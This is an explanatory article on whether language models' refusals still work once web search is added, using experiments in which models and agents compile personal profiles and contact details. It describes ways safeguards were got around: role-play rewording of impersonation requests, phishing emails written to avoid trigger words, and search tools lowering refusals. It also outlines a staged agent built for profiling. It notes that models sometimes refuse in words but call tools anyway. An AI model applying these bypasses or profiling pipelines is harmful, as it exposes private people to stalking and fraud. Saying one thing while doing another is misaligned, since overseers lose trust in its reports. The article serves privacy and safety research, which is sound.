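# Whether Safety Refusals Stop Language Models with Web Search from Compiling Personal Profiles

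## Refusals, search tools and personal profiles

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them to the public as chatbots and train them to refuse certain requests, on grounds of policy or harm, including many requests for private information about people. Researchers usually test refusals by asking a model a question and reading its reply. Many chatbots can now also search the web, and in several studies the refusal rate, the share of runs in which the model refuses, fell when researchers turned search on.

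A model's refusal to reveal where a private individual lives does not show whether it will also refuse to compile a personal profile, which is a collection of facts about one person combined from several sources. For example, a user might give a woman's name and ask for her address, and the model might decline. The user could then turn on web search and ask the same model to write up everything public about her. This second request doesn't mention an address, but a thorough answer may include one, along with her employer, her relatives and the places she goes in an ordinary week.

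### How developers train refusals

After its first round of training, on a very large body of text, a language model will continue almost any passage, harmful or harmless. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, mostly written conversations. Some of these pair a harmful request with the refusal the developer wants. Preference feedback usually follows, in which people, or another model standing in for them, compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Further training then makes replies like the preferred one more likely. With enough such comparisons, the model learns to refuse requests that resemble the ones refused in training.

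OpenAI changed this training method for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method in which the model first learns to reason over written policies. Training then penalizes unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones. This method judges the output rather than the apparent intent behind the request. That looks better suited to profiles, since a request for "everything public" reveals very little about intent and any harm lies in the finished document. The paper reports its safety gains on dual-use prompts, which have both innocent and harmful uses.

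Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Beyond Text* that developers still train and test safety overwhelmingly on text. A model can learn to write refusals very reliably without being as reliable when its next output is a command to software.

### How a search tool works

A search-enabled model is a language model connected to a web search tool. The model cannot open web pages by itself, so the software around it runs the searches. This software places a description of the tool in the model's context, which is the text the model reads before producing each output. When the model writes a query in the right format, the software sends it to a search service and adds the results to the context. The model reads the results and then writes either another query or its answer.

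Three set-ups recur in the research. With no tools, the model answers from parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone. With search, it sends one or a few queries and writes a reply based on the results. As an agent, it runs in a loop, choosing an action and reading the result until the task is done. Deep research mode is a commercial version of the agent set-up that searches for minutes and writes a long report. According to OpenAI's system card for *deep research*, the company trained that model to search, click, scroll, interpret files and combine information from many websites.

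Chatbots and agents differ in where a developer could apply a privacy rule. A plain chatbot can leak information only in its final answer, which the developer can filter. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue that agents remove this single checkpoint, because sensitive material also passes through queries, retrieved results and intermediate notes, many of which the user never sees. The full record of an agent's run, from the first query to the final answer, is called its trajectory. Most steps in a trajectory look harmless. For example, a query made of a name and a town is the same whether an old friend, a reporter or a stalker set the task.

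How closely a written refusal tracks the use of a tool is something researchers can measure. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls that the models made on these requests. A test that only looked for refusals in the text would have scored those runs as safe, although the model had called for the page. The experiment also shows why counting calls is not enough. The authors split the probability of a harmful response in two:

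P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to most of the rest from knowledge learned in training, for a total of 67.2%.

Gupta and colleagues compared how models handled matched requests in chat and with tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. Across five open-weight models, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matched version. The model with the lowest figure rarely called tools, but every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts in the tool version named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the set-up. Neither experiment asked for a personal profile, and the models are much weaker than those behind the leading chatbots. The percentages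 therefore do not apply to commercial products, but those products are still worth checking because a model can refuse in words and act anyway.

### Why public facts can add up to harm

A model can have reason to refuse to compile a profile even when every fact in it is already public. For example, a concert programme on the web might list a woman among the altos in an amateur choir, and the choir's own page might say that it rehearses every Tuesday from seven to nine in a church hall. Neither page is sensitive, and both have good reasons to exist. But a stranger who reads both can learn where to find her on a Tuesday evening and when she is likely to be away from home.

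*A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, lists aggregation among privacy harms. Aggregation means combining facts that each reveal little so that together they reveal much. In a passage quoted on the Open Rights Group's page about the paper, Solove adds that the combination can expose things the person never expected anyone to know when she gave out each fact.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts personal information, meaning any fact tied to an identifiable person, by how hard it is to find. Some facts, such as an email address, are stated on a page and can be found with an ordinary keyword search. Others must be inferred from a single text. For example, a local traffic term can reveal the writer's city, and a memory of watching a certain television series after school can reveal her approximate age. The hardest facts to find, such as the choir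 singer's Tuesday routine, appear in no single source and can only be worked out by combining several. A filter that checks web pages one at a time for sensitive content cannot catch these facts, because they first appear in the model's output.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how a profile can violate privacy even though nobody revealed a secret. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. On this view, privacy is appropriate flow, and secrecy is one special case. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition for passing the information on. The concert programme passes a singer's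 name from the choir to its audience to credit the performers. A profile keeps the subject but changes nearly everything else, since the recipient is now a stranger and the name no longer serves to credit a performer. Nissenbaum makes the same comparison to argue against the claim that "public is public" when courts move paper files onto the web.

Nissenbaum's theory does not settle every case. She asks whether the norms that govern simple data are enough to govern what someone infers from them. Few people hold a settled norm about combining a concert programme with a rehearsal schedule, so a developer who wants a model to respect such norms must first work out what they are.

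American law reached a related idea in a dispute over criminal records, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the public-record contents of one man's "rap sheet", its summary of his arrests and convictions. The FBI kept such sheets on more than 24 million people. An appeals court considered the man's privacy interest minimal because the underlying events were on record elsewhere, but the Supreme Court reversed. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Stevens contrasted the records that someone might find by diligently searching courthouses, county archives and police stations with "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He also argued that if the summary had been freely available, nobody would have needed to demand it from the FBI. The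 government said the man stood to lose "practical obscurity", the protection that scattered records give because collecting them takes effort.

Search-enabled models reduce that effort. Chen and colleagues built an auditing agent that typically starts with only a name and an affiliation. They report that it produces profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in under ten minutes, for less than three dollars each.

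The decision is a limited guide. The Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must release, and it said that privacy under the Constitution or in a private lawsuit was a separate matter. *The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2025) cites the case in support of privacy in public data, but acknowledges that many courts treat information exposed to the public as no longer private, and that many US state privacy laws exempt it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that scraping (the automated copying of web pages) only collects what a human visitor could collect by hand. Solove and Hartzog respond that collecting data so easily and at such a large scale is a different kind of activity. That response fits a company copying billions of photographs better than it fits a user asking about one neighbour,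 whom a patient person could research in a weekend. For a single profile, the stronger point is the time saved, because people who would never have spent a weekend on the research may well spend ten minutes.

Some profiles also serve good ends. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result in 1989 but not with a blanket rule, gave the example of a candidate for Congress with a recent conviction for tax fraud. The majority noted that people might want a rap sheet to write a news story, hire someone, rent out a house or confirm a suspicion. A model given a name and a request for everything public usually cannot tell these purposes apart, so refusing every such request would block much legitimate research.

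### Memorised facts and retrieved facts

Research on language models and privacy first focused on memorisation, a different danger from compiling profiles through web search. Models learn from text scraped off the web, some of which contains personal details, and may repeat those details word for word. The remedies act on the training process. Developers can filter the data, limit mathematically how much any one record affects the model, or try to make a finished model unlearn something.

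Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that this concern has crowded out more pressing ones. They collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and had a language model sort them by the kind of incident each addressed. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers, and exposure of users' conversations, for example through a breach at the provider, for 43.6%. Aggregation of public facts about a person accounted for 0.2%, or about three papers. The model's sorting matched a human check on 96% of a sample of 50, but a 4% error rate could easily change a count of three, so the 0.2% figure is unreliable. Such errors can't explain so large an imbalance, though the sample leaves out conferences on human–computer interaction, where some work on aggregation may have appeared.

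In one example of aggregation, ChatGPT's deep research mode found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to the security questions that protect online accounts.

How to interpret a refusal depends on whether the model can search or must rely on facts it memorised. Mireshghallah and Li conclude that verbatim leakage from a model's initial training poses little risk, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times in the data, though they consider memorisation during later fine-tuning a real danger. Most private individuals appear on only a handful of pages, so when a model without tools declines to give such a person's address, it probably had no address to give. The refusal is still correct behaviour, but it is easy to confuse with abstention, where a model gives no answer because it found none or is unsure. Once the same model can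 search, it can obtain the address, so a refusal withholds information it could have given.

Remedies for memorisation do not help at that point. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work implicitly assumed the threat ended once a model had unlearned the data. Even if a developer removed every trace of the choir singer from a model's training, the model could still find the concert programme and the rehearsal schedule on the web.

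## The KAIST experiments of 2024 on web tools and personal data

In the summer of 2024, researchers at KAIST, a university in South Korea, gave three commercial language models the same tasks with and without web tools. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference.

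The paper is an early source for the claim that connecting a model to the web can by itself make the model refuse less often. It also provides strong evidence that web tools made the models far better at finding personal information. Its evidence that the tools lowered refusals is weaker, and none of it comes from the task in which the models collected people's contact details.

### Three set-ups and three tasks

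Without tools, each model answered from what it had learned in training. A search agent could send queries to Google and reword them if the results didn't help, but it saw only the titles, links and short excerpts on a results page. A navigation agent could also open pages and follow links and buttons further into a site until it found what it needed. Nobody guided either agent between the request and the answer.

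The researchers accessed the models through APIs, the interfaces companies offer to programmers, and wrote the search and navigation software themselves. The results therefore apply to the models and not to consumer products such as ChatGPT, which may have had further filters.

One task was to collect the contact details of computer science professors. Another was to write a social media post in the voice of a named professor, supporting a claim the researchers had chosen. The last was to write a spear phishing email, which is a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient. Only the contact task resembles compiling a profile, although the agents also looked people up before writing the posts and emails.

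### Collecting contact details

For the contact task, the researchers started with only the names of ten leading universities. The agent first listed the computer science professors at each one. The researchers then asked it to find each professor's email address, phone number, office address and personal web page, one professor at a time. Including the name, the task covered five kinds of detail. Six human annotators checked the answers against the web.

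| Professors' details | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Names found, with navigation | 570 | 612 |
| Email addresses | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office addresses | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web pages | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone numbers | 71.4% | 62.4% |
| Average correct items per kind of detail, with navigation | 497.4 | 535.6 |
| Average correct items per kind of detail, no tools | 175.2 | 348.4 |

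The percentages are shares of only those professors whose names the agent had already found. The averages in the last two rows correspond to about 2,490 correct items for GPT-4o with navigation and 880 without tools.

Claude seems to have gained much less from web tools than GPT-4o, but its average without tools is misleading because correct names make up nearly half of the total. With no web access, it produced 1,384 names, of which only 795 were right, though that was still more correct names than either of its agents found. For the other four kinds of detail, Claude's average rose from about 237 correct items without tools to about 517 with navigation.

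The search agent did better than the models without tools but had trouble with office addresses and phone numbers. Kim and colleagues blame the excerpts on Google's results pages, which often mixed up the details of several professors.

Professors at famous universities are unusually easy targets, since they appear on many pages and a model may know their details from training. The researchers also tested a less public group, the students in the laboratories of 50 of these professors. GPT-4o with navigation listed the students with a precision (the share of listed names that were right) and recall (the share of real students that it listed) of 0.99. Without navigation, both were 0.28 or lower. Most private individuals are probably more like the students, which suggests that the figures for professors understate how much the tools add.

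Claude failed to produce a student list for 10% of the professors' websites. It followed only clearly labeled links and otherwise reported finding no student information, whereas GPT-4o also tried uncertain links. These failures were abstentions, so a test that counted every missing answer as a refusal would have overstated how protective Claude was.

The scoring was generous. An annotator counted a detail as found if any one of five separate tries matched the web. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

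P(at least one success in five) = 1 − (1 − p)^5

If the five tries for each professor were independent, a single-try success rate of about 47% would produce the reported 95.9% for email addresses, and about 22% would produce the 71.4% for phone numbers. Tries for the same professor probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the real single-try rates lie between these values and the reported ones. A user who got five conflicting answers would also have to work out which was right.

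The search agent took 9.1 seconds and 2.2 cents per professor on average. Navigation, which produced the high success rates, took an average of 53.5 seconds with GPT-4o and 43.3 seconds with Claude, according to the November 2024 version of the paper by Kim and colleagues. It also used roughly nine and seven times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which companies bill). At the paper's price of $15 per million tokens, navigation cost about 19 cents per professor with GPT-4o and 15 cents with Claude. Five tries would still cost less than a dollar per professor.

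Summaries of the work tend to omit these distinctions. KAIST's own announcement, *EE Prof. Seungwon Shin’s Team Validates Cyber Risks of LLMs*, gives a cost of 2 to 4 cents and then reports that the agent collected personal information with "up to 95.9% accuracy". The cost is for the search agent, while the accuracy figure is for the navigation agent and covers only email addresses, with five tries allowed.

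The announcement also states that the models' defences "can be easily bypassed", but does not mention that Gemini refused the contact task in every set-up. GPT-4o and Claude complied even without tools. The web tools therefore did not lower any model's refusal rate in this task, but they changed how much personal data a user got from GPT-4o and Claude.

Universities publish professors' office locations to help students and colleagues find them, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse to look one up. Collecting contact details for 570 professors from a list of universities is harder to defend, since no student needs that many and they could be used for spam. But once the researchers had the names, they asked about each professor separately, so the scale wasn't apparent from any single request for contact details. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o or Claude would have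 refused one request for everybody's details.

### Where search was followed by fewer refusals

The impersonation task used 50 of the professors and two claims, one recommending AI research and the other asserting that language models are highly secure against misuse. The models refused when the researchers asked plainly for an impersonation. The researchers then switched to a role-play prompt that presented the post as the professor's own, changing only the professor's name, university and claim each time.

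Even without tools, the reworded request nearly always worked. GPT-4o refused for one of the 50 professors on each claim, and Claude refused for seven on the claim about security. The search agents did not refuse for any of them.

The researchers then asked the models to write two further claims for ten professors and ten well-known figures from the technology industry. The first claim endorsed a cryptocurrency. Without tools, Claude refused to write it for 60% of the well-known figures and Gemini for 20%, while both wrote it for all the professors. With search, the models wrote it for everyone. The second claim promoted a harmful use of language models. Claude refused to write it, while GPT-4o and Gemini wrote it with or without search.

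The pattern suggests that the models without tools protected famous people more than obscure ones, but ten people in each group are too few to establish this. If it is true, the protection poorly matches the risk of profiling, since a private individual has more to lose from a stranger's attention and less chance of correcting a false post.

For the emails, the researchers avoided explicit words that would have triggered a refusal, and used their own addresses as targets. They varied what the email was meant to obtain. The November 2024 version of the paper gives the outcomes:

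| Purpose of the email | Set-up | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No tools | Complied | Complied | Refused |
| General | Search | Complied | Complied | Refused |
| Login credentials | No tools | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Login credentials | Search | Complied | Complied | Refused |
| Money | No tools | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Money | Search | Complied | Refused | Refused |

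Three of the nine comparisons changed when the researchers added search, all from refusal to compliance. The researchers found one more change in a separate check on the type of email address. Without tools, Claude refused to write to a personal Gmail address but accepted an institutional one. It accepted both when it had search.

Web access also made the models more capable of writing convincingly. With web navigation, 93.9% of GPT-4o's posts recommending AI research passed as the professor's own work, compared with 75.5% without tools. Language models judged the posts, and their verdicts matched those of human reviewers in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. For the emails, 60 volunteers read messages written for them and said what they would do. In the most effective variation, 28 of them (46.67%) said they would click the link, but this was a survey and did not test how people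 respond to emails in their ordinary inboxes.

### "Web Tool as Jailbreak"

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something it has learned to refuse. Kim and colleagues discuss their finding about refusals under the heading "Web Tool as Jailbreak", and suggest that web tools can bypass a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it.

The best evidence for this is that every reported change went in the same direction. With search, all three models refused less often to some extent, and the drop appeared in two quite different tasks. The paper reports no case in which a model wrote something without tools but refused with search. Random variation between runs would probably produce some such cases.

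The individual counts are small, though. Claude's refusals on the security claim involved seven professors. If search made no difference, each refusal was equally likely to occur in the no-tool run or the search run, so the chance of all seven occurring in the same run is 2 × (1/2)^7, or about 1.6%. That would be fairly convincing alone, but it is the most lopsided of six comparisons (three models and two claims), and the chance of at least one such result among six is as high as 9%. GPT-4o's single refusals could easily be due to chance.

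The email results are harder to assess because the table records one outcome for each combination and doesn't give the number of runs. "Refused" might mean one refusal or twenty, and a model that refused half the time could appear in either column. The complete reversal for GPT-4o looks like more than noise, but the table doesn't include enough data to estimate its size.

The role-play framing is a more serious reason to doubt the word "jailbreak". Plain requests for an impersonation drew refusals, but requests reworded as role-play mostly did not, even without search. Claude wrote 93 of 100 posts across the two original claims with no tools. The rewording had already removed most of the resistance, and search removed the rest. The paper doesn't report whether search would have weakened a refusal of a plainly worded request, which is the more relevant question for someone who asks a chatbot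 directly about a neighbour.

Search also did not overcome every refusal. Gemini refused all the emails and contact requests in every set-up, and Claude with search still refused to ask for money. Web access sometimes weakened refusals that were already inconsistent. Adding a tool changes several things, including the text in the model's context and the steps it takes before answering, and the experiment was not designed to separate these possible causes.

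The 2024 refusal rates are also weak evidence of how current products behave. The researchers last confirmed their results on September 1, 2024, and the companies have since replaced all three models. OpenAI has also changed how it trains refusals.

Newer models still give out contact details that they find on a page. In *PIIGuard*, Liu, Zha and Chen (2026) made news pages with the name, phone number, email and postal address of an invented reporter, and asked models for those details. GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave out all of them when the researchers supplied the page directly. Both are small, cheap models. Reporters publish contact details so that readers can use them, so the request was not plainly harmful. The result is consistent with the KAIST contact task, in which GPT-4o and Claude complied from the start. It doesn't show whether search lowers refusals, because the models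 had the page in every run.

### The proposed defences

Kim and colleagues propose that AI companies make their models obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should not access. They also recommend that websites list pages with personal information there. Making models obey the file would be cheap, and a company could do it for all its own products at once.

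Obeying a site's robots.txt file is voluntary. Its rules "are not a form of access authorization", according to *RFC 9309*, the Internet Engineering Task Force standard that defines them. In the KAIST experiments, the researchers' own software fetched the pages, so a rule built into a company's web crawler would not have applied. A determined user could avoid such a rule in the same way. A company could train the model to check the file before requesting a page, but the protection would then depend on the model's behaviour, as refusals do.

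The search agent never opened a page. It worked from excerpts that Google had already collected, so a university could stop it only by keeping its staff pages out of search results, which would make them harder for students and colleagues to find.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that websites publish less personal information, or show automated visitors scrambled or false details until someone takes a deliberate action, such as clicking a button. Publishing less is more dependable, because an agent can't retrieve a phone number from a site that doesn't publish it. Requiring a click would stop a simple scraper, but it might not stop an agent like the researchers' own, which they built to find and follow buttons.

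Liu and colleagues tested other measures that a page's owner could take alone. Simple character substitutions protected none of the details from GPT-5.4-nano and at most about 30% from the larger GPT-5.4-mini. Hidden instructions to leave out the contact details protected at least 97% of them when the researchers gave the page directly to each of three models.

The hidden text was less reliable on live websites. With GPT-5.4-nano it protected between 6% and 77% of the details, depending on its position on the page. With Claude Haiku 4.5 the range was 12% to 100%. When another model first removed suspicious text from the page, protection with GPT-5.4-nano ranged from 10.5% to 86%. The method also relies on models following instructions they find on web pages. Developers have good reason to train models not to do this, because attackers use the same technique to take control of agents.

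Kim and colleagues want stronger safeguards for more capable models, and cite Anthropic's policy of adding protections when a model passes set thresholds. They do not say what the threshold for collecting personal information should be. Their results suggest that it would have to be low, since GPT-4o could collect such information with only a search engine and a way to open pages.

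## The same request with search off and on

In a May 2026 study, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University in China, asked commercial models for everything they could find about one person, a request the KAIST experiments did not include. They compared how often the models refused with and without web search. Refusal rates were as high as 96.67% without search, but zero for every system with an ordinary search tool.

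This comparison is the most direct evidence that search weakens refusals of profiling requests. It is less conclusive than it looks from the figures, because the runs with search also went through different software, and some models may have declined without search only because they knew nothing about the person.

### Thirty researchers as subjects

The team randomly chose 30 first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference and obtained their consent by email. Each system received only a person's name and main affiliation. Human annotators then checked every fact and link the systems returned, merged duplicates and removed entries too vague to verify. Two annotators labelled the same 30% or so of the material and agreed on more than 95% of it.

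The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the refusal rates are for an earlier generation of products. Besides GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they include three Chinese models: Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. Some set-ups also included Meta AI and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. In the table, "reasoning" is a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

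| System | No tools | Search | Search and reasoning | Deep research mode | The team's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | 96.67% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.67% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3.33% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 (R1 with reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | – | – | 3.33% |
| Perplexity | – | 0% | – | 0% | – |
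| Meta AI | – | – | – | 0% | – |

A dash marks a combination that the team did not report. With search off, Qwen3 Coder refused for 29 of the 30 subjects (96.67%), while Doubao and Gemini each refused for 21. Qwen3 Coder and Doubao both fell to zero refusals with search on, and those drops are far too large to be chance, even in a sample this small. GPT-4o went from three refusals to none, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek V3 had no refusals with search off, so its count could not fall.

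Reasoning did not bring back any refusals, although it gives a model room to consider whether a request is appropriate. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not help models recognise requests that threaten privacy, and that commercial models lack a safeguard against such requests once search is on.

It is less clear whether the models should have refused. A conference organiser introducing a speaker might well enter the researcher's name and university and ask for a profile. The team chose academics as a worst case because publication lists and staff pages make them easy to find and facts about them easy to check. But a request to profile an academic also looks more innocent than a request to profile a nurse or a neighbour. The experiment had no comparison group of less public people, for whom a refusal would have been more clearly right.

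### What changed besides search

According to a note in the paper, the runs without tools used the companies' APIs, while the runs with search or reasoning used the official web apps. According to the paper's statement on its use of language models, however, all the experiments used APIs. If the note is right, turning search on also meant moving from a bare model to a finished product with its own instructions, filters and perhaps a different model version.

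Apart from Gemini's deep research mode, every refusal in the table came from a run through an API. The table would therefore look much the same if web apps refused less often than APIs, whether or not they searched. It's hard to guess whether running a model in an app makes refusals more or less likely. Companies often add filters to their consumer apps, which should produce more refusals, but they also write instructions for those apps that encourage the model to answer from search results.

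The team's own agent provides a partial check, because it could search but ran through the APIs. With the interface unchanged, Qwen3 Coder's refusal rate fell from 96.67% of the subjects without tools to 16.67% inside the agent, and Gemini's fell from 70% to 3.33%. But the agent also replaced one plain request with many narrow ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search either. The KAIST researchers had used APIs throughout, so their comparison didn't involve a change of interface.

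The labels on the reasoning runs are also doubtful. According to Alibaba's model card, Qwen3 Coder supports only a non-thinking mode, so the web app may have used another model when the researchers turned reasoning on. When OpenAI announced o3-mini, a small reasoning model, it told free ChatGPT users that they could try it by selecting "Reason", so a run labelled "GPT-4o with reasoning" may have used o3-mini instead.

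Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) avoided this kind of bundling in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They used separate steps to add an agent-style instruction, the tools, and a command to use them.

### Gemini's four refusal rates

Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the request for 70% of the 30 subjects without tools, for none with search and reasoning, for all 30 in deep research mode, and for one inside the team's agent. The team did not report a run with search alone, so the drop from 70% to zero could be due to search, reasoning or the change from API to app. Reasoning seems the least likely cause, because the paper lists the same version of Gemini as both its basic and its reasoning model.

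The 100% figure is the most interesting of the four. Gemini always complied in one Google product and never in another, though both search the web, which suggests that refusing isn't a fixed habit of the model. A result of 30 out of 30 looks more like a rule the product applies before any research starts than the model's judgment of each case. The paper doesn't establish this, though, and a technical fault or account restriction could also have left all 30 requests without a report.

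It is also unclear which model the deep research product used. Google's *Deep Research is now available on Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental* offered that model to paying subscribers in April 2025. A month later, Google's *The latest updates for Deep Research in Gemini* (2025) announced that the feature could also run on 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model. The model the team got would have depended on the date of the test and the type of account.

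A smaller test by Chen and colleagues gives further reason to think that refusals depend on the product as well as the model. They took usernames at random from social media and other large platforms with built-in AI assistants, and sent each assistant ten requests for profiles. Reddit's assistant and Google's own service both run on Gemini models, but Reddit's rejected the requests and Google's answered them. WeChat's assistant, which uses DeepSeek-R1 alongside a model from WeChat's owner, Tencent, also rejected the requests. The assistant on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, uses DeepSeek-R1 too, but it answered them. Most of the platforms answered direct requests. When the team reported the problem to those that produced profiles, only Feishu, a workplace app, indicated that it planned to act.

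These results come from only ten requests per platform, and the assistants may have had access to different data, but they are consistent with Gemini's results. A company can make somebody else's model refuse profiling requests, and it can also release a product that doesn't usually refuse them even though its own bare model does. A refusal rate measured through an API is therefore a poor guide to how the app will respond to the public.

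### What the refusals withheld

Without search, the models had almost nothing correct to disclose. The reported averages imply that the five models made about 270 claims about the 30 people, of which only two were correct, both from Gemini. GPT-4o made about 112 claims and DeepSeek V3 about 87, all of them wrong. When the other models refused, they mostly avoided making more false claims.

A more useful measure than the refusal rate is how many correct facts a user gets for each person asked about:

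correct facts per person = (1 − refusal rate) × facts per completed profile × share of facts that are correct

Applied to the figures from Chen and colleagues, the formula gives these results:

| System | No tools | Search | Search and reasoning | Deep research mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 5.4 | 8.5 | – |
| Perplexity | – | 5.6 | – | 2.9 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
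| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 (R1 with reasoning) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | – |
| Meta AI | – | – | – | 0.1 |

GPT-4o refused for only three people even without search, but its share of correct facts rose from zero to 70.61% with search and to 92.39% with both search and reasoning. Qwen3 Coder refused 29 times without search and never with it, but users got only one correct fact for every two people because 91.8% of the facts it stated were wrong.

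Gemini with search and reasoning complied every time and stated 16.9 facts per person, of which only 3.75% were correct. It revealed so little that the breach of privacy was minor, but it could still do harm because a reader couldn't easily tell which facts were true. The paper doesn't explain the errors. A plausible cause is that Gemini confused people who share a name, in which case a user could get a stranger's history under the subject's name.

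Models almost never answered correctly without search, which also raises the question of whether they declined for safety reasons or because they didn't know the answer. Chen and colleagues count every run in which a model declines to answer as a refusal, and treat the refusal rate as a sign of the model's approach to safety. Their count may therefore include replies that the model has no information about a researcher.

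von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, drew this distinction in a study of how models decline requests. They sorted refusals into 16 categories, covering both requests that a model should not fulfil and requests that it cannot fulfil, and noted that earlier datasets often covered only the first kind. The profiling study doesn't report its refusals in this way. Its 0% results with search are unaffected, because a model that always complied neither refused nor abstained. The 70% and 96.67% results are the ones in doubt.

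Some of the refusals without tools were probably abstentions for lack of information. The subjects were first authors at a single conference, many of them perhaps students, and the models that did answer got almost everything wrong. A well-calibrated model should have declined most of these requests for that reason alone. But a lack of information can't easily explain why Gemini refused every time in deep research mode, where it could have looked the people up. We therefore don't know how much true refusals dropped, and for Qwen3 Coder the drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to 29 people out of 30.

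### An agent built for profiling

The team's own agent, IcebergExplorer, shows how much a determined user could get from the same models. It divides the job into stages and repeats them for up to five rounds:

1. **Query.** The model writes search queries based on the profile so far.
2. **Filter.** It scores the short excerpts that come back and discards the unpromising ones before the agent opens any page.
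3. **Extract.** It reduces each remaining page to the passages about the subject and checks that they concern the right person.
4. **Update.** It compares the new material with the profile and adds, replaces or deletes facts. A model that can interpret images describes any pictures.
5. **Infer.** It draws conclusions from several sources together and notes gaps for the next round of queries to fill.

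The stages correspond to the paper's three tiers of personal information. The agent collects stated facts (*direct identifiable information*) while filtering and checking, works out facts implied by a single source (*contextually inferred information*) when it updates the profile, and combines sources into *aggregated mosaic information* only in the final stage.

In a survey of 60 other people, participants rated the third tier as the most invasive in each of six scenarios, including dating, online gaming and work. They disagreed widely about whether compiling a profile from public data invades privacy at all. The team recruited them through institutional mailing lists and academic networks, and about 69% were men, so the survey is weak evidence of wider opinion.

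For comparison, three doctoral students in computer science compiled profiles of the same 30 researchers by hand. The paper calls them human experts.

| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Share correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.70 | 79.21% | 13.5 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.93 | 93.05% | 20.9 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70.32 | 92.44% | 5.3 minutes |
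| Agent with Qwen3 Coder | 19.23 | 78.20% | 2.0 minutes |
| Doctoral students | 15.40 | 100% | 18.2 minutes |

With Gemini, the agent found more than six times as many facts as the students, though it was slower than they were and got about seven facts wrong in each profile. The paper's headline claim of over 90% accuracy within ten minutes fits the agent with GPT-4o, but with Gemini the average run took more than 20 minutes.

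The students may have stopped once they thought they had a reasonable profile, whereas the agent kept searching for up to five rounds. The annotators also counted facts at the smallest level they could verify, which favours a program that lists every publication separately. The agent's lead is probably too large for these differences to explain fully, but the six-to-one ratio shouldn't be read as a measure of skill.

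The number of facts is also a poor measure of harm, because some facts are much more sensitive than others and a stalker might need only one of the sensitive ones. The largest categories were the subjects' accomplishments and their "digital footprint" (profile links and public posts). On a seven-point sensitivity scale, survey participants rated accomplishments 3.1 and the digital footprint 4.1, compared with 6.9 for location and 6.5 for relationships. The agent found very little about health or finances, but it produced facts about where people lived or worked and whom they knew. On average across the four models, 86.78% of the location facts and 93.53% of the relationship facts were correct.

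The claim that a profile costs less than three dollars is correct, but not quite for the reason the paper gives. With Gemini, the agent used about 565,000 tokens per person, including both the text the model read and the text it wrote. Chen and colleagues priced these at about 63 cents per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Even if the model had written every token, the total would have been $2.83.

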